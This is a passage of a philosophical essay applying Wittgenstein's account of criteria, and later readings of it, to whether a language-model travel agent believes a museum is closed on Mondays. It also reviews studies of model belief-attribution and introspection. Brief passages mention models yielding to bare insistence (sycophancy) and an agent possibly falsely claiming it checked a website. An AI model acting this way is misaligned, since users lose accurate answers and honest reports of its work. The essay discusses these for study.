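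Wittgenstein himself suggests that words for pain replace natural expressions of it. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences, which Wittgenstein calls new pain-behaviour. The opponent asks whether "pain" therefore means crying. Wittgenstein denies this, saying that the words replace the crying rather than describe it. A behaviourist would have to say that the words describe the crying or a readiness to cry.

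The denial is believable only if outward criteria fall short of proof. If groaning and clutching one's leg logically guaranteed pain, pain-behaviour without pain would be a contradiction. But Wittgenstein says that no difference could be greater than the one between having pain and lacking it. If groaning were only a symptom, we would face the regress about the red patch again. He therefore needs a relation between behaviour and pain that is weaker than definition but does not depend on observed correlations.

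### Stating the relation exactly

Let *p* be a claim such as "he has toothache", and let *C* be a description of how someone behaves. On the most common modern account, *C* is a criterion for *p* if three things are true:

1. The meaning of *p* makes *C* good evidence for *p*.
2. *C* does not entail *p*, so *C* can be true when *p* is false.
3. There is some further fact *D*, consistent with *C*, that would cancel the support *C* gives to *p*.

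A fact such as *D* is a defeater. If *C* is that a man is holding his cheek and moaning, and *p* is that he has a toothache, *D* might be that he is rehearsing a play. The third condition implies the second. If *C* entailed *p*, then *C* and *D* together would also entail *p*, because adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid. Since adding *D* removes the support for *p*, *C* can't entail *p*. A defeater need not be evidence that *p* is false. An actor may have a real toothache, and learning about the rehearsal only removes our reason for thinking he does.

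A definition leaves no room for defeaters. Once we know that a man has never married, no further discovery could show that he is not a bachelor. Inductive evidence can be defeated, but whether something counts as inductive evidence depends on how the world happens to be. If red patches had accompanied hunger instead of toothache, a red patch would have been no reason to say "toothache". The criterial relation is unusual because a criterion necessarily supports a claim without guaranteeing that it is true. If moaning and holding one's cheek gave a community no reason at all to apply a certain word, that word would not mean "has toothache".

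Wittgenstein never states the relation in this form, and his first example does not fit it. The bacillus is part of the definition of angina, so once it is found, no further evidence could overturn the diagnosis. Some other criteria in the *Investigations* do not clearly allow for exceptions either. The three conditions are therefore a reconstruction, and commentators have disagreed about it since the 1950s.

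### Rival readings

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, gave an early and influential reading of criteria in his 1954 review of the *Investigations*. In Malcolm's view, a criterion settles the question. If a man falls, screams and clutches his leg, a witness has no room to doubt that he is in pain. Malcolm still denied that a description of this behaviour entails that the man is in pain. The behaviour is a criterion only in certain circumstances, and the man might have been acting or under hypnosis. The list of such possibilities has no definite end, so no description could rule them all out and prove that he is in pain. But in a particular case we may see that the man isn't acting or under hypnosis, and then we can be certain.

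The text gives good support for the importance of circumstances. Wittgenstein asks us to cut one minute of a coronation out of its surroundings, in which a man in robes is having a crown placed on his head. In a society where gold was the cheapest of metals and people thought its gleam vulgar, the same minute would have no dignity. Malcolm's claim that criteria give certainty is harder to support from the text. Wittgenstein does dare the reader to doubt someone else's fear or pain in a real case, but this shows only that we often don't doubt, and people can be wrong about things they don't doubt.

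Rogers Albritton made a more cautious proposal in a 1959 article on Wittgenstein's use of the term "criterion". He found that a criterion in the *Blue Book* is often logically sufficient for what it is a criterion of, as the bacillus is for angina. For the *Investigations*, he suggested that when a man behaves in a certain way in certain circumstances, this entails that anyone aware of the behaviour is justified in saying he has toothache, but not that he has it. The justification holds unless there is a special reason to say something more guarded.

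Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who later wrote a commentary on the *Investigations* together, developed this into the account with three conditions. Hacker set out a version in *Insight and Illusion* (1972), and Baker made criteria the basis of a theory of meaning in a 1974 article. On their account, grammar (in Wittgenstein's wide sense of the rules for using words) determines which behaviour supports which claims about the mind, and that support holds unless there is a defeater. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who refuses to say that the moaning man has toothache. They need a reason specific to his case, and the general possibility of pretence is not enough. Both men later gave up the larger theory of meaning, but the idea of defeasible support fixed by grammar remained influential.

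In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Stanley Cavell argued that criteria settle what something is, not whether it exists. A man who pretends to be in pain has to do what people in pain do, or he would not be pretending to be in *pain*. The criteria of pain are therefore present in the pretence too, and from them we can tell that he is either suffering or faking pain, rather than an itch or a fit of rage. No further criterion establishes that the pain is real. Cavell concluded that the sceptic is right that criteria can't guarantee that another person is in pain, but wrong to treat this as a gap in our knowledge. In his view, our relation to other people's suffering depends on whether we acknowledge it, and someone who knows that a man is in pain can still fail to do that.

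John McDowell attacked defeasible criteria in his 1982 lecture *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge*. Suppose that Anna and Ben each watch a different man moan and hold his cheek. Anna's man has toothache, and Ben's is a skilful actor. On the defeasible account, Anna and Ben have the same grounds for ascribing toothache, because in both cases the criteria are present and no defeater has appeared. Ben does not know that his man has toothache, because the man hasn't. It is then unclear how Anna can know that hers has, since the only difference is the toothache itself, and the account places that fact beyond everything available to her. For all she can tell, her man might be acting too.

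The objection has some force. A lottery player who will almost certainly lose still does not know that she will, so strong support for something true is not always enough for knowledge. But the example is not decisive, because most contemporary epistemologists think people can know things on grounds that leave some possibility of error. They may say that Anna knows because she can reliably recognise toothache in circumstances like hers, whereas the lottery player relies only on odds. A defender of Baker and Hacker can give this answer, although it makes Anna's knowledge depend partly on facts outside the criteria.

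McDowell argues instead that Anna and Ben have different grounds for their judgements. In the genuine case, Anna sees a man expressing his toothache, and the fact that he has one is manifest to her. Ben sees only something that looks like this, so the criteria merely seem to be present. Philosophers call such a view disjunctivism because it treats an appearance as either a manifest fact or the mere appearance of one. On this reading, true criteria cannot be defeated, and when we find a supposed defeater, we discover that we never had the criterion.

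McDowell accepts that Anna is fallible. Conant (2025), in *Resolute Disjunctivism*, quotes a passage on perception in which McDowell says that infallible knowledge of how things seem to someone is not infallible knowledge of which case he is in. Anna can't rule out being in Ben's position by examining her experience more carefully. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* sets out a difficulty with this admission. The sceptic argues that because genuine and illusory experiences are indistinguishable, the genuine ones offer no better grounds. McDowell wants to accept the premise but reject the inference. However, if Anna's grounds include the fact itself, and she can tell on reflection what her grounds are, she should be able to tell that she isn't in Ben's position. McDowell's premises then look inconsistent. He could respond that a person can have better grounds without being able to prove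 that she has them, but this gives Anna no further way to check whether the man is acting.

### The charge of operationalism

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor rejected the whole approach in their 1965 article *Operationalism and Ordinary Language*. Operationalism is the doctrine, associated with the physicist Percy Bridgman, that the meaning of a scientific term is the set of operations by which we apply it. If "length" is defined by the procedures for measuring length, for example, then a new method of measurement introduces a new concept, which is an awkward consequence. Chihara and Fodor argued that Wittgenstein makes the same mistake about the mind when he ties the meaning of "pain" or "dream" to our ways of telling that someone is in pain or has dreamt.

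Chihara and Fodor took their main example from Malcolm's book *Dreaming* (1959). Malcolm held that the criterion for having dreamt is what people report when they wake up. Physiologists had recently begun to use eye movements and electrical recordings from the brain to find out when and for how long sleepers dream. Malcolm argued that using such measurements as the criterion would introduce a new concept of dreaming. Chihara and Fodor found it far more natural to say that the physiologists had discovered something about dreams, in the old sense of the word.

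Chihara and Fodor also thought that some evidence is neither a criterion nor a symptom. When a charged particle passes through a cloud chamber, it leaves a trail of droplets, and the physicist infers the particle from the trail. The trail is not a criterion, because "charged particle" doesn't mean something that leaves trails of droplets. It is not a symptom either, because no one first observed particles without trails or instruments and then found a correlation. The physicist accepts the inference because it belongs to a theory that explains the trails and many other things. Chihara and Fodor proposed that we justify claims about other people's minds in a similar way. Talk of beliefs, desires and pains forms an explanatory system, which we accept because, as a whole, it is simple, plausible and good at predicting what people do.

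A follower of Wittgenstein can answer the charge of operationalism fairly easily, at least on the defeasible reading. For Bridgman, a set of operations is the whole meaning of a term, whereas a word like "toothache" has many criteria, each of which can mislead in a particular case. We can also accept new kinds of evidence without changing the concept. In his remark about doctors, Wittgenstein even expects that a symptom will sometimes become a criterion. Malcolm's account of dreaming is more vulnerable to the charge, because it treats a single kind of report as settling whether someone dreamed.

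In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein also warns against mistaking a new way of speaking for a discovery. He has no objection to calling a certain kind of painless tooth decay "unconscious toothache", since we can always translate the phrase back into ordinary language. But a scientist may then announce that toothache can exist without anyone's knowing of it, as if he were overturning a common prejudice, when he has only introduced a new way of talking about bad teeth. Similarly, a researcher who calls some measurable property of a language model "belief" has to show that it has enough in common with what people already call belief. Chihara and Fodor could accept this. They would point out that the eye movements associated with dreaming occur at about the times when woken sleepers report dreams, so the new evidence fits a theory that already includes the reports.

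Wittgensteinians reply that the theory view gets the order of learning wrong, because people must be able to pick out pain before they can have a theory about it. A child who has learned to say "it hurts" is not putting forward a hypothesis to explain his own crying, and the adults who comfort him are not testing one. Chihara and Fodor answered that children may pick up a rich system of connected concepts from very little explicit teaching, and that how a person learned a word is a separate question from what now justifies its use. Someone who learned "whale" from a picture book may still defer to a biologist about whether an animal is one.

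Chihara and Fodor seem right that the regress about the red patch doesn't establish §580 on its own. The regress assumes that every reason for applying a word rests either on the word's meaning or on an observed correlation, and the cloud chamber is a counterexample. To show that explanatory inference cannot be the basis of our talk about minds, Wittgenstein has to rely on his account of how we learn such talk. That account is plausible for pain but less obviously right for belief, which has no natural expression as plain as a cry.

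### Applying the readings to the museum agent

Suppose the record consists only of the agent's message, the Sunday tickets and the objection to Monday, and nobody knows of any unusual instruction. Suppose also, for the moment, that when a person behaves this way, the behaviour is a criterion for belief.

On Malcolm's reading, if the circumstances are right, the agent's conduct establishes beyond doubt that it believes the museum is closed, and if they are wrong, its conduct is no criterion at all. Malcolm would probably have said they are wrong. In a 1958 article on other minds, he considered H. H. Price's example of a rustling tree that produces intelligible English sentences. He denied that the tree could meet the criteria for understanding them, because a tree can't look at things, point to them or fetch them. The museum agent can at least search and buy, so this reason applies only partly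 to it, but Malcolm's view that circumstances matter still applies.

Under Albritton's formula, the user may say that the agent believes it unless she has a special reason to say something more guarded. People disagree about whether "it is a language model" is such a reason, and the formula doesn't settle the question. Baker and Hacker's account would support saying, provisionally, that the agent believes it. Someone who declines to say so has to name a defeater, meaning something that cancels this support. "It might only be producing text" is not enough unless he can explain why producing text in this way does that.

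On Cavell's reading, the record shows that the agent has displayed a belief that the museum is closed on Mondays, rather than a hope that it is or a guess about its opening hours. It does not show whether the display is genuine or counterfeit, and no amount of similar behaviour would. On McDowell's reading, if the agent does believe that the museum is closed, the user may be able to see this in what it does, and so know it. Otherwise she has seen only the appearance of a criterion. The record looks the same either way, so she cannot use McDowell's reading to find out whether the agent has the belief.

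Chihara and Fodor's approach is to compare explanations. The hypothesis that the agent believes the museum is closed on Mondays would explain all three actions and predicts others, such as warning a second traveller who asks about Monday in the same conversation. It has to be compared with other hypotheses that explain the same actions, and evidence from inside the network would be as admissible as evidence from its behaviour.

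Suppose that the operator's log contains an instruction, which the user never saw, to treat the museum as closed on Mondays for the purposes of the test. Everyone will agree that the agent's three actions no longer justify saying that it believes what it wrote, but the readings differ over why. Malcolm would say that the circumstances were wrong, so the actions were never a criterion. For Albritton, the user was entitled to say that the agent believed it, but no longer is. For Baker and Hacker, the actions were a criterion, but the instruction defeated it; the agent may still believe that the museum is closed as well as following the instruction. Cavell would not need to revise anything, since the criteria had only ever shown what was being displayed. McDowell would say that, unless the agent also believed it, the user had only seemed to see a belief. Chihara and Fodor would say that the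 instruction explains the three actions at least as well as the belief did.

These differences affect what an observer should do before she finds any log. Baker and Hacker's version is the easiest to work with, since the observer looks for particular defeaters and can use the word "believes" until she finds one. This works only if the criteria that people learned for one another also apply to the agent. Anyone who denies that they apply thinks there was never any support to defeat in the museum case, so he is not offering a defeater.

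## What Wittgenstein says about believing

Wittgenstein worked out his account of outward criteria mainly for pain, and belief differs from pain in ways that matter for the museum case. One difference is that "I believe" doesn't take the place of a cry, the way "it hurts" does. In the *Philosophy of Psychology* fragment, late remarks printed in earlier editions as Part II of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that if he had to show someone what fear is, he would act it. He thinks he could hardly do this for hope, and he leaves open whether he could do it for belief.

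A belief also has content. A groan may show only that a man is in pain, but conduct that gives us a reason to say "she believes" must also show what she believes. It can do this only in combination with what she wants. A woman who takes an umbrella out on a sunny morning probably believes that it will rain, provided she wants to stay dry and isn't returning the umbrella to a friend. Similarly, the museum agent's Sunday tickets are evidence of what it believes about Monday only because it is working for a user who wants to get in.

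### Neither a feeling nor a thought

In §§472–481 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers the belief that fire burns. Nothing could induce him to put his hand into a flame, although he has burnt himself only in the past. He says that the belief that fire will burn him is of the same kind as the fear that it will, and that this shows what certainty is. Someone who believes this and keeps his hand away from the flame need not have a feeling of confidence, a silent "yes" that accompanies a thought, or any thought about the future resembling the past.

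Wittgenstein then asks whether you have reasons for believing that the hotplate will burn you, and whether you need any. When he asks himself why he expects the table to resist his finger, a hundred reasons present themselves, "each drowning out the voice of the others". He points out that "For what reasons do you believe this?" can mean either what you derived the belief from or what you can now say in its favour. Most people never derived their belief about the hotplate from anything, but they can easily support it when asked. If someone said that no information about the past could convince him about the future, Wittgenstein would not understand him, and would ask what that person does call a reason.

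In the best-known example, from §575, a man sits down on a chair. He of course believes that it will bear him, but he never thinks of its collapsing. Wittgenstein contrasts him with someone who says that he held fast to a belief in spite of everything another man did. The second person does think about his belief, and may have to struggle repeatedly to keep his attitude. We say "believed" in both cases, so the word can't stand for an episode of thinking. Expecting is similar, since "I'm expecting him" can mean that I am eagerly awaiting someone, or only that I would be surprised if he didn't come.

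Wittgenstein doesn't think a feeling explains belief either. In §578, he asks what it is to believe Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. He says that a feeling of certainty on hearing it "would not interest us", and suggests looking at where the belief takes the believer. If she says that it makes her search for a proof, we should then look at what her searching consists in. This last step is necessary because a mathematician with no opinion might also search for a proof, though a believer would probably spend less time looking for a counterexample.

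These remarks weaken a common objection to machine belief, that a language model cannot feel convinced of anything, because the man on the chair had a belief without feeling convinced either. The remarks also limit what an observer can learn from an agent's written reasoning. If the museum agent bought the Sunday tickets without writing about Mondays, it could still have a belief about them. Writing "the museum is closed on Mondays" in its reasoning would be one more piece of behaviour to weigh with the rest.

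In §573, Wittgenstein asks what an opinion is a state of, and answers that it is Mr N.N. who has the opinion, not his soul or mind. By analogy, the believer in the museum case would be the agent, not some part of the network. The analogy is of limited help because philosophers disagree about what "the agent" refers to, whereas everybody knows which man Mr N.N. is.

### A disposition without a duration

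Wittgenstein returned to the subject in the late 1940s, in manuscripts published as *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*. Morelli (2018), in *Wittgenstein on dispositions as abilities*, identifies §§43, 45, 178 and 243 of the second volume as the places where Wittgenstein classes believing as a disposition rather than a state of consciousness. In §45, his states of consciousness include seeing a picture, hearing a tone and being in pain, whereas he calls believing, knowing, understanding and intending dispositions "for the moment". A lapse of consciousness or attention interrupts a pain but not a belief. We hardly ever say that someone has believed something uninterruptedly since yesterday. Her belief would be interrupted if she stopped believing it for a time, but she does not stop believing it when she falls asleep.

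A similar idea appears in *Zettel*, another posthumous collection, in a remark that Mole (2018) defends against the charge of obscurity. Wittgenstein says that verbs such as "see", "believe" and "wish" do not signify phenomena, although psychology observes "the phenomena of" seeing, believing and wishing. One can time a headache with a stopwatch but not a belief, even if one could say roughly when a person came to hold the belief and gave it up.

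The point about duration matters for language models because the network does no work on a conversation between messages. If belief were like pain, it would be hard to see how the museum agent could believe anything between lunchtime and the user's evening message. But a disposition can last through such a gap, as the sleeper's does, if the agent would still answer and plan in the same way when the user wrote again. The weights and the text of the conversation are enough to preserve that disposition, though whether it amounts to belief remains open.

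Wittgenstein was more hesitant than the many later philosophers who turned the comparison with dispositions into a theory of what belief is. In §102 of the fragment, he says he is inclined to think that believing persists whether or not anyone expresses it, and so is "a kind of disposition of the believing person". Other people's words and behaviour reveal this disposition to him. Then he asks how he recognises it in himself. It seems that he would have to listen to himself talking and draw inferences from what he hears, as other people do, but people don't normally find out what they believe this way. Some of his followers have concluded that a belief is not a disposition at all, and that we should explain the word by its connections with other words, such as "doubt", "surprise" and "reason".

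### Moore's paradox

The problem about one's own case appears in a puzzle that Wittgenstein named after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is absurd to say, yet it doesn't contradict itself, because it is often raining when someone doesn't believe that it is. "It was raining, but I didn't believe it" and "It is raining, but she doesn't believe it" both make perfect sense.

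A common modern explanation uses a little logic. Let *p* be "it is raining" and let B*p* be "I believe that *p*". The absurd sentence is then

*p* and not-B*p*.

Suppose I believe the whole sentence, "*p* and not-B*p*". Anyone who believes a conjunction believes each part, so I believe *p*, and B*p* is true. But the second half of the sentence denies B*p*, so the sentence is false. The sentence can be true, but never while I believe it. This explains why nobody could hold such a belief correctly, though it assumes that "I believe" describes a fact about me, just as "she believes" describes a fact about her.

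Wittgenstein observes that we use the assertion "I believe it's raining" in much the same way as "It's raining", but supposing that I believe it's raining is quite different from supposing that it's raining. I can suppose that I believe it's raining and that the streets are dry. He questions the proposal that "I believe" describes my state of mind and so indirectly asserts the fact believed, as I might describe a photograph in order to describe what it shows. I can also say that a photograph is a good likeness, so if belief worked the same way, I could say, "I believe it's raining, and my belief is reliable, so I rely on it." But nobody consults their own beliefs as they would an instrument. Wittgenstein writes, "One can mistrust one's own senses, but not one's own belief." He adds that a verb meaning "to believe falsely" would have no meaningful first-person present.

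Philosophers call an utterance such as "I believe it's raining" an avowal when it expresses the speaker's state without reporting an observation of it. I answer the question "Do you believe it's raining?" by looking out of the window, not by examining my own mind. But I say "She believes it's raining" on the basis of what she says and does. For Wright (2000), in *Self-Knowledge*, the central problem about knowledge of our own minds is why, in an important basic class of cases, our impressions of them are groundless: we don't base them on evidence, though other people usually take our word for them.

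Wittgenstein allows for exceptions. Someone who wonders whether he really loves a woman or is only fooling himself may call up memories and imagine how he would feel in various situations, and Wittgenstein counts this as introspection (§587). In unusual circumstances, a person could even say, "Judging from my words, this is what I believe". A report about the world can also serve mainly to inform us about the speaker. A teacher who asks a pupil for the capital of Peru already knows it, and learns from the answer what the pupil thinks. Most factual questions in tests of language models are like this. A tester could learn about the agent from the same sentence, "the museum is closed on Mondays", that the traveller uses to learn about the museum.

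### A list of criteria

Wittgenstein never drew up a list of criteria for belief, but his remarks and our ordinary practice suggest the following. We have good reason to say that a woman believes something if:

1. she asserts it, and nothing suggests that she is insincere;
2. she acts as if it were so, given what she wants;
3. she is surprised if it turns out to be false;
4. she would bet on it at suitable odds;
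5. she can give reasons for it when someone asks;
6. she gives it up when she meets good evidence against it, but not just because someone insists.

The idea of betting owes more to Frank Ramsey, Wittgenstein's friend at Cambridge, who proposed in 1926 to measure the strength of a belief by how far a person would act on it. None of the six criteria is necessary or sufficient for belief. The man on the chair asserted nothing, bet nothing and gave no reasons, and he may never have learned whether he would have been surprised. Even when a criterion is met, other facts can defeat it. We usually rely on several at once, and what counts as enough varies with the case.

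The museum agent asserted that the museum is closed on Mondays and acted by booking Sunday. When the user later proposed Monday, the agent objected. This objection is another assertion, and also some evidence of how the agent responds to correction, because it did not simply accept a plan that conflicted with what it had written. But the user never disputed the opening hours. In a better test, the user would first insist, without evidence, that the museum opens on Mondays, and then show the agent a new notice from the museum saying so. An agent that believed the museum was closed on Mondays should resist the insistence but change its mind after seeing the notice. Language models often give in to bare insistence, which researchers call sycophancy, so an agent that passed only the second part would have given little evidence of belief.

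The record doesn't show the agent expressing surprise. To test for surprise, the user could ask it to check the café prices on the museum's website, and arrange for the page to show Monday opening hours. A human travel agent would probably stop and say, "That's odd, I thought it was closed." If the AI agent mentioned the conflict unprompted and checked the tickets again, it would meet the criterion as far as conduct goes. If it copied down the prices and carried on, that would be only weak evidence that it didn't believe what it wrote, since people miss things too.

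A bet is easy to arrange, because agents spend money. Suppose that for two euros more the Sunday ticket would also be valid on Monday, and that being able to choose either day would be worth 20 euros to the user if the museum were open on both. If *q* is the chance that it is open on Monday, the upgrade is worth 20*q* euros, so the agent should buy it only if *q* is more than 0.1. An agent that buys the upgrade just after writing flatly that the museum is closed on Mondays is not acting on what it wrote. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that highly capable models would often choose consistently in such cases. However, the agent bets with the user's money, and it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to lose.

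If asked why it thinks the museum is closed, the agent might cite the museum's website. Wittgenstein distinguishes between what a belief came from and what the believer can now say for it. The distinction applies here because a fluent model can give a reason that had nothing to do with its answer. This is partly easier to check for an agent than for a person, because the log records whether the agent opened the website before it answered. If it didn't, its reason may still be a good one, just as most people can give good reasons for believing that a hotplate will burn them, even if the belief didn't come from those reasons. But the agent would be wrong to say that it had looked up the hours.

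### When people fail the criteria

People sometimes fail these criteria even when we readily call them believers, and religious belief is the standard case. In lectures from 1938, which survive in students' notes, Wittgenstein described a man who believes in a Last Judgement. The man might have no evidence that a scientist would accept, and might not even offer any, so he would do poorly on reasons and correction. He would do very well on action, because his belief would govern his whole life, including the risks he took and the pleasures he gave up.

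Other believers show the opposite pattern. In a 2007 essay on what he calls meta-atheism, Georges Rey argued that many educated adults who profess belief in God do not, at some level, believe it. One of his reasons was that they mourn the dead much as unbelievers do, although they say the dead are in a far better place. Neil Van Leeuwen proposed in 2014 that religious "credence" is a different attitude from ordinary factual belief, one that guides behaviour mainly in religious settings and is much less sensitive to evidence. On his view, a churchgoer can sincerely say that God is watching without believing it in the way she believes that the bus leaves at ten.

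One could also conclude that "believes" has a different use in religion, with different criteria. This is closer to Wittgenstein's own view, and it doesn't require us to say that millions of people are mistaken about what they believe. But it makes the list less useful for deciding hard cases, since a defender of machine belief could say, whenever an agent fails a criterion, that the word has a special use for agents too. That defence is weaker for agents than for religious people, who have a long-established practice of calling themselves believers, arguing about who is one, and treating some conduct as showing a lack of faith. The museum's opening hours are also an ordinary factual matter, and for such matters we expect a believer to meet most of the criteria.

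### What models do with "I believe"

If the museum agent had written "I believe the museum is closed on Mondays," the words "I believe" would often only have made the claim more cautious. Wittgenstein warns against treating a hesitant assertion as an assertion of hesitancy, so the sentence is still mainly about the museum. In this respect it works like an avowal. To use the phrase properly, the agent would have to use it when it was prepared to say that the museum was closed and to act accordingly, and give up both when it learned otherwise. It would not have to examine its own state.

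But an avowal expresses a state of the speaker, so the agent's sentence is an avowal only if the agent has a belief to express. If it doesn't, it has produced only the form of an avowal, as a character in a novel does. So the words "I believe" give almost no further evidence that the agent believes what it says. The plain sentence "the museum is closed on Mondays" already counts as an assertion, and models learn from text in which the prefix is common.

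Chatbots sometimes say that, as AI systems, they have no beliefs. An agent that writes "The museum is closed on Mondays, but as an AI I don't believe anything" has produced a version of Moore's absurd sentence, and a user might reasonably wonder whether to rely on the first half. We could treat the disclaimer as a theory about machines that the agent repeats because developers trained it to, and the claim about the museum as the part it acts on. Similarly, a few philosophers hold that beliefs do not exist, yet they still tell you when it is raining, and we judge whether they believe it by whether they take an umbrella. The disclaimer is therefore weak evidence against belief, just as saying "I believe" is weak evidence for it.

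*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence on whether models understand the word "believe" when other people use it. The study tested fifteen models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, on 13,000 questions built from 500 true sentences in ten subjects and a false version of each. In one task, the user says that she believes something and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is always yes. The models were right 92.1% of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% when it was false. They were right 80.7% of the time when the false belief belonged to a third person, such as "James".

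The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covered 24 models and found the same gap. Newer models got 95% of the third-person questions about false beliefs right, but only 62.6% of the first-person ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, got 14.4% of the first-person questions right. These models now have more capable successors, so the figures are better evidence of how the mistake arises than of how often current systems make it.

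The errors are of more than one kind. A user told GPT-4o that she believed Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and asked whether she believed it. The model answered no, because they had not won it, although they had. It mistook what she was asking, but understandably. Someone who says "I believe that they won" is normally making a claim about the prize, so a listener who disagrees will naturally dispute that claim. "James believes that they won" doesn't invite this response, which may partly explain why models do better with James. Another user said she believed that cracking her knuckles would give her arthritis. GPT-4o replied that it could not determine whether she believed this, since only she knew what she believed. This mistake is worse, because it treats belief as a private object, like the beetle in the box, when she had just told the model what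 she believed.

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models lack a secure grasp of the difference between belief and fact. Their results show that the models used "believe" unreliably in these cases. But the results concern how a model handles other people's beliefs, so they do not establish whether it has beliefs of its own. A young child who can't yet say what someone else believes may still believe that there are biscuits in the tin.

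### Can a model report its own states?

If the agent's "I believe" were a report and not an avowal, the agent would need some access to its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tests for such access that the AI company Anthropic ran on its own Claude models. Lindsey isolated the pattern of activity associated with a concept by recording a model's activations on a text that contained the concept and subtracting its activations on a comparison text. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected "thought". In one example, the pattern came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

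Lindsey requires a model's description of its own state to be correct and to depend on that state, so that a different state would produce a different description. The model must not work out the description by reading its own earlier words. It must also in some way represent the fact that it is in that state, though the experiments give only indirect evidence of this. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time when he chose the right layer and strength for the injection. He stresses that the models usually fail and that they may invent other details, such as that a thought feels "overly intense".

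Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that is easier to score. A model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, without changing the text. The model has to name the affected position or answer "none". Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, accuracy was 54.5% for a small Qwen model, 44.3% for a Llama model and 66.0% for a Gemma model. These figures are for favourable cases, because the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that models located best in earlier trials. False alarms varied a great deal with the labels. With no injection, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in 96.7% of trials when the labels were letters in order, but in only 13.3% when they were shuffled digits.

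As a control, Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size. Accuracy fell below chance, so the models were not just reacting to any disturbance of that strength. The researchers also traced the answers to particular attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A small group of heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal activity, the model tended to stop reporting a position, even if the later heads still had the information about where the change was.

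Critics doubt that this is introspection. Zou and colleagues cite Singh and others, who argue that the results fit a general ability to detect anomalies, and Hahami and others, who found that an injection can make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. The second problem does not affect a task with ten positions. Zou and colleagues reply to the first that detecting an internal anomaly is introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it in the second, so the transcript contained no clue. The answers still carried information about which concept it had been. The researchers interpret this more cautiously than Zou and colleagues do. They suggest that the injected pattern persists and later processing reads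 it, and they do not claim that the model has a dedicated capacity for monitoring its own states.

That dispute matters less for belief than it may seem, because people don't usually monitor themselves in order to say "I believe it's raining". A model that couldn't monitor itself could still avow beliefs if it had any, and being able to monitor itself wouldn't show that it had them. The concepts injected in these experiments are things like bread or shouting, and having the concept of bread active doesn't amount to taking anything to be true. A model that detects the injected concept and says so has reported something about itself, but not a belief.

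Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more closely on avowal. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. In the fragment, Wittgenstein says that his attitude to his own words is "wholly different from that of others", and that if he listened to the words coming from his mouth, he could say that someone else was speaking. A model takes in its own replies as text, so it can seem only to listen to itself. The experiment suggests that it can sometimes do more, because whether it accepted the word depended on its earlier activations as well as on the transcript.

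The injection also led the model to claim as its own a word it had not produced. People make similar mistakes. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most failed to notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. A comparable test for the museum agent would be to insert "the museum is open on Mondays" into one of its earlier messages and see whether it denied writing the sentence or started booking for Monday.

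## Belief as a pattern of dispositions or a product of interpretation

Several of the tests proposed for the museum agent, such as the bare insistence that the museum opens on Mondays or the cheap ticket upgrade, concern what it would do in situations that have not arisen. Wittgenstein's remarks suggest treating the results as reasons for or against using the word "believes". Two later theories go further. According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions to act and react. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if and only if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls both theories "shallow" because they make no specific claims about a believer's inner workings. On "deep" theories, beliefs are internal states that represent the world and cause behaviour.

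Both theories can handle the human travel agent who turned out to be reading lines for a training film. Her case seemed to show that belief can't consist in behaviour, since finding the script changed nothing she had said or done. But it does change what we expect her to do next. Once the filming stops, she may well visit the museum on a Monday herself. A dispositionalist can say that she never had the whole pattern, and only seemed to because we had seen so little of her behaviour.

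### From thin ice to a formula

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic dispositional account in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin says so readily, objects when others deny it and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Ryle compared mental words to "brittle". To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if someone struck it, not to report something going on inside it. Unlike brittleness, a belief shows itself in indefinitely many ways.

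Ryle was less troubled than Wittgenstein by how we know our own dispositions. He thought we learn about ourselves in much the same way as we learn about other people, although we usually have more evidence about ourselves. This makes his account easier to apply to a machine, because it doesn't require any special authority about oneself, but it fits poorly with how people answer the question "Do you believe it's raining?"

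Not everyone who believes that the ice is thin keeps off it, since a skater who hoped to fall through would head straight for it. Robert Stalnaker built this dependence on desire into a pair of definitions in his book *Inquiry* (1984), which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, take as a standard statement of the view. Put in terms of a person, they say:

- She desires *P* if she is disposed to do what would tend to make *P* true, supposing that her beliefs were true.
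- She believes *P* if she is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy her desires, supposing that *P* and her other beliefs were true.

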